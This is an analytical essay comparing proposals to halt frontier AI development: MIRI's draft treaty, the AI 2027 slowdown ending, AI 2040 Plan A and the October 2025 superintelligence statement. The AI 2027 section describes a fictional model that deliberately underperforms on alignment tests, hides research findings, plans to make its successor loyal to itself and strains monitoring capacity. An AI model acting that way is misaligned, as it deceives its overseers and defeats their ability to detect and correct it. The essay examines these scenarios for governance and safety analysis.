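The owner of an undeclared cluster could thus exceed the monitoring threshold in just over a week and the post-training limit in two and a half months. Only the last threshold is practically out of reach, because it would take a run of 730 days. MIRI describes such a run as unprecedentedly long, but says only that governments "might" detect it. With 1,000 H100s at the same efficiency, the run would take less than 12 days, so the size of undeclared clusters matters a great deal.

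The calculation assumes that the clusters stay separate. If eight of them could train one model together over the internet without losing speed, they would need only three months. Article V forbids owners to network small clusters this way. Scher and colleagues have also added a rule, absent from an earlier version, that counts a cluster as large if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even if its chips are slow. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarizes a forthcoming report on the weakness that networked clusters create.

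Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would come under the rule by accident. Universities might, since MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 says a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about this size. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely.

Finding the clusters is the hard part. Governments would have 120 days to locate them all and bring them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In the companion post, MIRI says that a limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Finding small clusters would depend heavily on sales records and informers, and the draft offers asylum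 to whistleblowers and their families.

Other articles require monitoring of chip factories and allow up to twenty short-notice inspections per country each year. As a last resort, Article XII permits cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence, including in countries that never signed.

### The research that would have to stop

Better algorithms could make 10^24 FLOP enough for a dangerous model, so Article VIII also restricts research. Two of its four categories concern software. One covers better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed. The other covers methods for training across many scattered computers or for evading the thresholds. The hardware categories are stricter and include any advance in making AI chips and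 any faster or more efficient design.

A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research under monitoring if they made it available for review. They would have to stop "prohibited" research ("banned" in an earlier draft), and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The draft does not list the topics in each class, so researchers would have to wait for the division to decide.

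Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry about sudden jumps in algorithms as well as steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress at once. A jump like that during a halt could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips and fall outside the FLOP limits.

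The draft keeps work on particular applications legal and encourages it, with examples including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. This condition is easy to apply to a program that reads X-rays but harder for an AI system meant for scientific discovery in general.

Article VIII is narrower than its commentary. The article restricts better *training* methods that would have a large effect. According to the commentary, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better algorithms for inference. Research on getting better answers from an unchanged model would probably be allowed under the article, but it would fall within the ban the commentary describes.

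To enforce the rules, Article IX provides for interviews with scientists who used to do restricted research, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They think intelligence agencies could track much of such a small group. They are less confident about catching a handful of people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers.

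### Alignment research has no express protection

None of the fifteen articles mentions alignment research. It is legal by default, because Article VIII restricts only work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Studying the weights of an existing model to find out how it works would seem to be allowed. Developing a better training method for making models follow instructions is more likely to be restricted, because the method could also make models more capable, and the Research Controls division would decide which effect counted for more.

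The nearest thing to an exemption is in Article IV, under which the technical body may authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval. Safety evaluations test a model's abilities or behavior, but many alignment experiments involve training a model differently, so they would need to come under "other activities". The United States and China could each veto any carve-out.

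MIRI's *Summary* describes these exemptions as covering specialized runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes", which sounds a little more generous to alignment researchers than the article's wording. But the summary is informal, and a lawyer would rely on the article.

Scher and colleagues clearly want alignment research to happen. An appendix describes how countries might move toward the agreement in stages, and in the fifth stage the world directs its capacity toward the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence, with alignment research listed first. But they call these stages a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and the appendix doesn't give anyone the right to run an experiment. Adding alignment research to the activities that Article VIII expressly permits would be an easy improvement, although the drafters would have to define it tightly enough that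 companies couldn't relabel their ordinary work as alignment research.

### What could keep running

Companies could continue to offer their existing models. Article VII would put their chips under continuous monitoring, mainly to make sure that operators who say they are answering users' questions aren't secretly training a model. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors had no reliable way to check a facility, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

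This generous treatment of existing models depends on the halt beginning before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research, which is the stated aim. If the halt began later, a company could get forbidden research done by running a model it already had, so governments would need to monitor inference too. Scher and colleagues expect this to be more invasive and don't know how hard it would be. Checking what millions of conversations with an existing model are about is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

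In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much in this way. A government adopting the draft later would have to reassess this for the models available then, and if it reached a different conclusion, Article VII would need considerable additions. To detect smaller changes, Article XIII would let the technical body test models that developers train within the limits. Scher and colleagues also want the body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better.

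### Changes between versions

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The two versions set the same FLOP limits and differ mostly in who decides and how much research has to stop.

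| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 countries, mostly deciding by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Approval of medium-sized runs | Automatic after 30 days without a reply | In writing from both countries' inspectors |
| Permitted techniques | No whitelist | Whitelist only |
| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body, subject to either country's veto |
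| Restricted software research | Any improvement in frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Large improvements only |
| Other kinds of AI | All research restricted | Restricted if it advances toward superintelligence |
| Alignment research | Voluntary funding | Not mentioned |

The later draft has stricter training rules for developers. Under Article IV of the book's draft, an agency's failure to answer within a month counted as consent, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. The later draft is more lenient for researchers, because it no longer automatically restricts ordinary improvements in efficiency. The alignment clause in the book's draft would only have let countries contribute money to alignment and interpretability research if they wished, so alignment researchers lose a possible source of funds by its removal, but no legal protection.

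The 2026 versions keep the main numbers. MIRI's May summary repeats the three thresholds and the 16-chip limit. The abstract that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 still says, as the original did, that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", even though they had warned that delay could make it less effective. MIRI has kept working on the weak points and lists six new workshop papers, including one on restricting AI research and another on distributed training (MIRI 2026).

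### When the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may have to last for decades, and they suggest conditions for lifting it:

- a strong alignment research field that has been solving alignment-related problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
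- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution

World leaders might also want to deal first with problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. The drafters think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also don't think anyone should count on AI systems to do the alignment research faster.

The first condition is more concrete than PauseAI's "provably safe AI", because people can examine and debate a record of solved problems. But it doesn't define which problems would count or how many years are enough. Researchers would have to build most of that record on models far weaker than a superintelligence, so the second condition, which requires methods that work for superintelligence itself, would be much harder to meet. The articles neither protect nor fund the field that has to produce the record.

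These conditions appear only in the report that accompanies the draft, where Scher and colleagues say that the requirements for ending the halt "may include" them. The articles contain no test for ending it. Under Article XIV, the United States and China could amend the agreement whenever both agreed, whether or not anyone had solved alignment, and either could keep the halt going by refusing. Amendment was harder under the book's draft, because an objection from any member country could block it.

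The halt could also end badly. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders who suspect a secret project and must decide whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. A country may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then started working toward superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack its data centers.

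## Reading a halt triggered by signs of misalignment: the AI 2027 slowdown

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has no limit set in advance, unlike the proposals from the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and MIRI, which all set one, however vaguely. The fictional company OpenBrain keeps building stronger models until its researchers find signs that the newest, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee then decides whether to continue.

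Kokotajlo and colleagues place these events in the autumn of 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The order of events and the gaps between them therefore matter more than the dates.

### What a research multiplier measures

Kokotajlo and colleagues rate each model by its research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms and includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company gets as much done in a week as it otherwise would in a week and a half.

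The multiplier describes relative speed, so even a very high one doesn't mean endless progress. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-level model every year, and would run into physical limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and the AI systems would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

OpenBrain's multiplier climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 25 in August, and 50 in September, when Agent-4 arrives. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The multiplier isn't far higher because research also requires experiments, and the copies have to share a limited number of chips to run them.

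### The evidence against Agent-4

Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and the small part of its training meant to make it honest also rewarded answers that only looked honest. OpenBrain now relies on Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec, OpenBrain's written list of goals and rules for its models.

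The first clue comes from a test in which Agent-3, an older model, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a model worse at everything, but the noisy copies do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately using some of its capability to underperform on them. Agent-4 had expected a test like this and also underperformed on a few unrelated tasks so that the comparison would look normal, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use.

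Researchers also have interpretability probes, small detectors that infer what a network is "thinking" about from its internal activity. The probes indicate that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Some of that is innocent, since alignment research is partly about those subjects, but the signals also appear during unrelated work.

OpenBrain's alignment team also has evidence from experiments on models it deliberately made misaligned. These experiments show that the company's current methods would neither reliably detect scheming nor remove it, but they don't show that Agent-4 itself is scheming.

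The less worried staff reasonably reply that the probes are known to give false alarms, so all the warnings could be false. They also argue that a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure data centers. But Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, and Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that using 1 percent of OpenBrain's computing power for monitoring would cover only about a tenth of Agent-4's computation, even with a monitor that takes little computing power to run.

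In August, government and company officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centers "where anything suspicious is detected". In September the researchers detect something suspicious, and the company's leaders hesitate. Nobody has agreed how much suspicion is enough, or who decides. Anyone drafting a halt of this kind should settle both points before there is a valuable model to defend.

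### Two votes on the same evidence

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The proposal might have gone no further, but in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

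In response to the leak, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments call for a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests a compromise of giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while the company continues at almost full speed.

The committee has the same evidence in both endings, but it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending. Either result would become the other if two members changed their votes.

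The race ending also shows a weakness of any halt that depends on warning signs. OpenBrain makes quick changes to the Spec and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs disappear although Agent-4 is as misaligned as before. A company that must stop when it sees warning signs has a strong incentive to get rid of them. A FLOP limit doesn't have this problem, because retraining a model can't reduce the compute already used to train it.

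### What OpenBrain actually stops

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running after the vote. It first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies have been communicating, so they have to message each other in English. Weaker models read all the messages and look for lies, and the alignment team uses the lies they find to train a lie detector.

The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, about five times the expertise it had before. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. The team concludes that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and was hiding its discoveries so that it could use them on Agent-5.

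OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only at this point, and restarts Agent-3 and other older models to continue the work. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that OpenBrain's leaders needed this much evidence, though far less would have convinced most people.

The halt covers one model at one company. OpenBrain may still train new models of any size, and it spends October doing so. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to shut down the frontier projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. China is under no restriction. It seeks a mutual slowdown in December, but the two governments reach no agreement.

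### From Safer-1 to superintelligence in six months

After the vote, the research agenda with the most resources is making models think in readable English. Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that it passes to itself and no human can read. OpenBrain goes back to an earlier stage of Agent-2's training, removes the neuralese, and trains a new model, Safer-1, that has to write out its reasoning before it answers, known as its chain of thought.

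| Date | Model | Research multiplier | Alignment | Can humans follow its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70 | Misaligned | No |
| October 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | Misaligned | Yes |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | About 70 | Aligned | Yes |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | Good enough to satisfy the researchers | No, but Safer-2 can |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 | Not given | Disputed | No |

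The figure for Safer-2 follows from a footnote in *AI 2027*, which puts its performance at roughly the level of Agent-4 in October.

With Safer-1, OpenBrain's research multiplier falls by more than two-thirds, to 20. Two months of research at that rate still amount to more than three years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so even the slowest part of the slowdown is much faster than human researchers could manage. By February, Safer-3 is nearly three times as useful for research as the model whose signs of misalignment triggered the halt.

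The delay is also surprisingly short. Safer-4 is far better than the best humans in every field by April 2028, six months after the vote. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI is at a similar level by the middle of the year. OpenBrain spends the time on a different way of building superintelligence and never limits how capable its models may become.

### AI does most of the alignment work

Safer-1 has mostly the same training as Agent-4, so it also learns the wrong goals. But people can read its thoughts and would quickly notice any substantial plotting, so OpenBrain considers it safe to use as a researcher.

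The alignment team then trains many versions in different environments and compares the Spec with the goals that show up in each version's reasoning. When a version has learned the wrong goals, the team changes the training and tries again, eventually producing Safer-2. The improved training might sometimes hide from the model that it is being trained, which makes good behavior harder to fake. It might have AI systems debate each other to expose errors. OpenBrain might also raise the share of computing power used for alignment training from 1 percent to about 40 percent.

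In the slowdown, AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI. The human researchers read reports on experiments, argue about them and decide what to trust. Most of them are new, since the alignment team grows from about ten people in September to hundreds by January.

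OpenBrain enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because its staff can't keep up with frontier research alone and think they can keep the model under control. Safer-1, the first trustworthy model, therefore depends partly on the work of a model that the company has caught sabotaging alignment research. AI 2027 doesn't explain how anyone checked that work.

### When the slowdown ends

AI 2027 implies that the halt ends, without a committee vote, once human researchers are persuaded by what they read in the models' reasoning. They are persuaded by January, when Safer-2 is already working on Safer-3.

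Only a model whose reasoning people can read can meet this condition directly. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and its reasoning is no longer transparent to humans. The researchers rely on Safer-2 to follow that reasoning, and they accept a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe to use. By Safer-4, AI systems have written most of the safety case and most of the tests. Some staff beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain continues.

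Each step is defensible if the one before it was sound. If Safer-2 only appeared to be aligned, everything built on it would have the same flaw, and by then people would be unable to find it on their own. A drafter using this exit condition could require that humans be able to read the reasoning of every new model. That rule would have stopped OpenBrain at Safer-2, and the company would probably have lost its lead because China had not agreed to any limits.

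### Objections to the slowdown ending

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the scenario as impressive, but treats the race ending as the only realistic one and criticizes the slowdown ending for its "wildly optimistic miracles."

A lot has to go right in the slowdown ending. The misaligned model makes a mistake in choosing which tests to fail, an employee talks to a newspaper, and the committee narrowly votes for caution. The researchers then find a training method that instills the right goals within about three months. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the ending as their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck and an intense effort, and acknowledge that it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions".

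Another doubt, raised in the LessWrong forum post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, is whether AI systems that think in readable text can become capable enough. A model that passes lists of numbers to itself can carry more information from one step to the next than one that must put everything into words. In the scenario, Safer-2 catches up with Agent-4 while thinking in English, but OpenBrain returns to a less readable design for Safer-3. If readable models could not get much beyond a multiplier of 20, OpenBrain would face a much longer halt or a much earlier return to models it could not read.

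The written reasoning must also reflect what the model is doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues give some basis for hoping it will, citing a case in which OpenAI researchers caught models cheating on their tasks partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chains of thought. To keep such reasoning honest, OpenBrain doesn't reward thoughts for looking nice, and it uses software to paraphrase them, which would scramble any hidden code. Yet the team discards one version after another until it finds one whose thoughts look right. This could also select for a model whose thoughts only seem honest, although it puts less pressure on the model than rewarding nice thoughts directly.

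The most important objection to a halt triggered by signs of misalignment is that the signs may never appear. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that scheming like Agent-4's would go undetected. Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman, especially at AI research, and they are unsure how much effort or expertise a real company would put into looking. They also suspect that a misaligned model might not need to misbehave very much to align its successor to itself, which would leave little to find. An absence of warning signs could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it is good at hiding, and a halt that depends only on those signs would not be triggered in either case.

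OpenBrain hands much of its daily operation to Agent-4 before anyone suspects the model, so the warning, if it comes at all, comes late. A halt based on evidence of misconduct requires a model capable of serious misconduct, so anyone relying on such a halt accepts some danger before it can begin.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending partly to get criticism from people more optimistic than themselves. They don't recommend it, but they observe that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. They invited those companies to publish their own scenarios, even if only ten pages long.

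### The group's own recommendation: *AI 2040: Plan A*

Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote the AI Futures Project's 2026 recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops one model while its Chinese rival keeps going. Plan A starts by removing that competitive pressure. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, describes a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors faster than people can follow. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave governments little time to prepare.

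Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not a co-author this time, explains the scenario's political logic in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that it has lost control of the situation. Its analysts insist that China will continue its research if America slows down alone, so the remaining option is joint regulation. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to verify where the chips are and what the data centers are doing. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads the scenario as an argument for a treaty on computing power instead of voluntary company promises. The treaty's tools include monitored data centers, openness about research and limits on growth.

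Plan A involves two pauses. According to the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, governments first declare their computing power and pause training while they negotiate, then training resumes under the agreed rules. The long pause comes years later. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarized the Kokotajlo interview, place it in the mid-2030s, at the level of "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field. That level is much higher than any limit in the open letter, PauseAI's proposal or MIRI's agreement, but still below superintelligence, which arrives in 2040.

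### Why the pause comes so late

Stopping at this level is meant to provide AI systems strong enough to do the alignment research, and years in which to use them. A supplement to the scenario goes into more detail, but for a worse situation called Plan C, in which there is no treaty, only a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The supplement describes itself as a rough draft and says that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

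*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the supplement, puts the recommended stopping point at the lowest level of general ability at which people could hand the work over to AI. At a minimum, the systems must be able to automate AI research and continuing safety research, after some narrow improvements. The definition covers only ability, so a model can reach this level while badly misaligned. The pause is for fixing that misalignment before the company hands anything over.

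OpenBrain faced almost exactly the situation in Plan C, with a lead of two months. Under this rule it would have stopped because of what Agent-4 could do, whether or not anybody had caught it lying. That is a clear improvement on waiting for a whistleblower, but instead of detecting misalignment, the company would have to recognize when the system had reached the right level of capability. A system might be excellent at coding experiments and poor at conceptual research that is hard to check. Such a system could speed up AI development enormously before it was ready to take over safety work.

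The supplement also allows for exceptions. A company might stop sooner if it could no longer control stronger models, or if its lead was long enough to allow an extra pause. It might go further if it had found a reliable way to prevent scheming in stronger models but hadn't finished preparing the handover. The supplement predicts that real companies will do worse than this. They will increase capabilities too quickly and hand control to AI without ever deciding to, because people will have become too slow to follow events.

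### How Plan A's pause would end, and its chances

According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, alignment research continues under the treaty until AI systems are aligned, and people then hand over control to them. The scenario's guess for the handover date is 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment isn't achieved. The plan therefore makes ending the pause depend on research results, a condition that was only informal in the slowdown ending. Governments also have time to apply this condition because no rival is two months behind.

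The group rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. Some readers thought its main reason was that a worldwide pause would eventually break down and leave everyone where they started. Plan A runs the same risk while its own pause lasts. If the treaty collapsed in 2037, both governments would have AI as good as the best human experts, and the race would resume from a much more dangerous point than after an earlier halt.

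Kokotajlo thinks the world economy might double every year in the 2030s, even during the slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. Semafor also reported criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the warnings about extinction.

AI systems may need to be philosophically competent, as well as aligned, before people hand the remaining problems to them. One of the plan's authors, replying to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggested that AI systems might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all of these problems, in which case handing the problems to them would be basically right. The same author conceded that this competence may be very difficult to achieve and may not arise by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

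One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned the politics, pointing out that the plan assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The commenter also wondered why the US government wouldn't take over the AI companies in such an emergency, which is close to what the President does in the slowdown ending.

Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5 to 20 percent, and a risk of catastrophe of about 15 percent even if governments follow the plan. In October, Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) put the authors' odds for Plan A at 3 to 15 percent. It listed Plan D, in which a company's safety team has little power to slow anything down, as their most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt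 Plan A. He testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

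## Reading a ban on superintelligence: the October 2025 statement

The halts in the *AI 2027* slowdown and in Plan A come late, after AI has become very capable. The Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 may also leave a lot of room for development, depending on how one reads its single sentence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that this development "will be done safely and controllably".

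| Question | Answer in the statement |
|---|---|
| What do the drafters measure? | Ability, described in words, with no test |
| At what level? | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Which activities must stop? | "Development", with no list of activities |
| What triggers the halt? | No trigger or starting date |
| What happens to existing models? | Not mentioned |
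| What ends the halt? | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, both required |

The description of superintelligence comes from a preamble headed "Context". Strictly speaking, the sentence that people signed contains no definition at all.

The preamble's wording is also imprecise. "All humans" could mean every individual or everyone working together, and an AI that outperforms the world's best chemist may still not outperform a thousand chemists with laboratories. "Essentially all" requires breadth, so a model that surpassed everyone at programming and AI research but had poor long-term memory might not count. It might count under the looser definition in the launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which uses "most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly".

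Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, mentioned one possible measure in *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast debate about the statement. A paper he co-wrote scores models on their progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability in all areas. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Someone drafting a ban could use the same method, but the scale stops at AGI, well below superintelligence.

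The statement has no enforcing body or penalties either. MIRI's draft agreement is one detailed way to put such a ban into practice. Another is the US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News's *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The bill's exit conditions differ from the statement's. Its pause on advanced AI would last until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to Barrett's *Sanders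 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

### Two readings of "development"

On a narrow reading, the statement calls for a ban only on projects to build superintelligence. Companies could legally keep training stronger models, including models that match or surpass human AI researchers, such as Agent-4, which the fictional company OpenBrain builds in the scenario "AI 2027".

On a broad reading, "development" includes the steps that lead to superintelligence. The most important step is automated AI research, because it could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, the Future of Life Institute argues that a company whose model was better than its researchers at improving AI would have a tremendous incentive to automate their work. If people lost control during the rapid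 progress that followed, they might never regain it.

Both readings are hard to apply. Under the narrow one, a company may not know beforehand that its next system will be superintelligent, and if AI systems improve themselves quickly, its work may go from legal to illegal within weeks. Under the broad one, a drafter needs some way to decide which steps are close enough to superintelligence to ban, since better chips and better data also lead toward it.

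In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, suggests forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. This rule would allow a company to train an ordinary chatbot but not to start an automated research program that might build a superintelligence on its own, whatever the company intended. Automated AI research would be allowed while the systems were weak and forbidden once they became strong enough. Mowshowitz did not expect this to slow AI much in the next few years if the statement's critics were right that superintelligence was further off.

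### What the organizers and signatories have said

At first the organizers did not clearly choose either reading. In the debate, Tegmark compared automated AI researchers to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He asked why there were binding rules for gain-of-function research but none for automated AI research. This suggests the broad reading, but he was asking for automated research to be regulated, not banned.

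*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a project of the institute, repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence and adds a separate rule against AI systems designed to "autonomously self-improve". The drafters may have thought the superintelligence ban didn't cover self-improvement, or wanted to remove any doubt that it did.

In September, the institute's new president called for a halt to developing recursive self-improvement, and for requiring companies to get licenses before both development and release (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Four days later, its policy director asked countries to make companies "limit" the use of recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). A limit could leave some automated research legal, and Brakel's condition for lifting it doesn't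 mention the public. Still, both demands go well beyond the narrow reading. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, before the statement, had already argued for a lower limit, opposing the building of AGI as well as superintelligence.

The signatories' readings differ more widely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of advancing safely toward superintelligence by working out how to design systems that cannot harm people. Mary-Anne Williams of UNSW Sydney wrote in Asia Times that she and the other signatories were calling for "superintelligence research to stop". Taken literally, her demand could stop some of the research Bengio wants.

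Jon Wolfsthal, a former US national security official, applied the demand to AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, but said only that it must not be "unleashed" until developers know it cannot escape human control. That wording would allow a company to build AGI and keep it in the laboratory. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, signed because he opposes a rush to superintelligence, "especially via recursive self-improvement".

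None of them wants anyone to build an uncontrolled superintelligence. But a company would need to know how many of the earlier steps should stop, and they disagree about that.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a later statement by about 1,337 employees of AI companies, is clearer about which activity to control, namely "automated AI development." The employees ask the US government only to support work on tools for pacing it, and they don't ask anyone to stop. Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted the statement in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*.

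### Why the statement is one sentence long

The institute wanted opposition to a rush to superintelligence to become "common knowledge", meaning that people hold the view and know that others hold it too. A senator who privately worries about superintelligence may be more willing to say so after seeing a retired admiral and a Nobel laureate sign.

A short text also suited people who agreed on little else. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. So did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Tegmark said their reasons varied. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and many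 religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. A clause on any of these subjects might have put off some signatories. Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement but signed this one.

The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute counted 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected, so most people who signed did so within the first ten days.

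The October 2025 statement may be less specific because of the reaction to the 2023 letter. Mowshowitz says that critics spent years using the letter to mock anyone who thought advanced AI might be dangerous, as if they all wanted an immediate pause. The new statement has no number or date to attack, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, still called it a "Stop AI" letter.

Because the statement is so brief, nobody can use it to tell whether a company is complying. A company could automate its AI research and sincerely say that it was not developing superintelligence. It could also redefine "superintelligence". Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg had talked about superintelligence almost as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses.

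### Can anyone apply an undefined ban?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against Tegmark in the debate. He said a ban would require a law that defined superintelligence. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up AI research, and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. Such a system might be harmless, but a ban would forbid it under many plausible definitions. In practice, he expected lawmakers to ban "GPT N plus 2", the model after next, because it sounded too frightening.

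Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out specific plans. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement. He has a point, because an inspector can check a child's age, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

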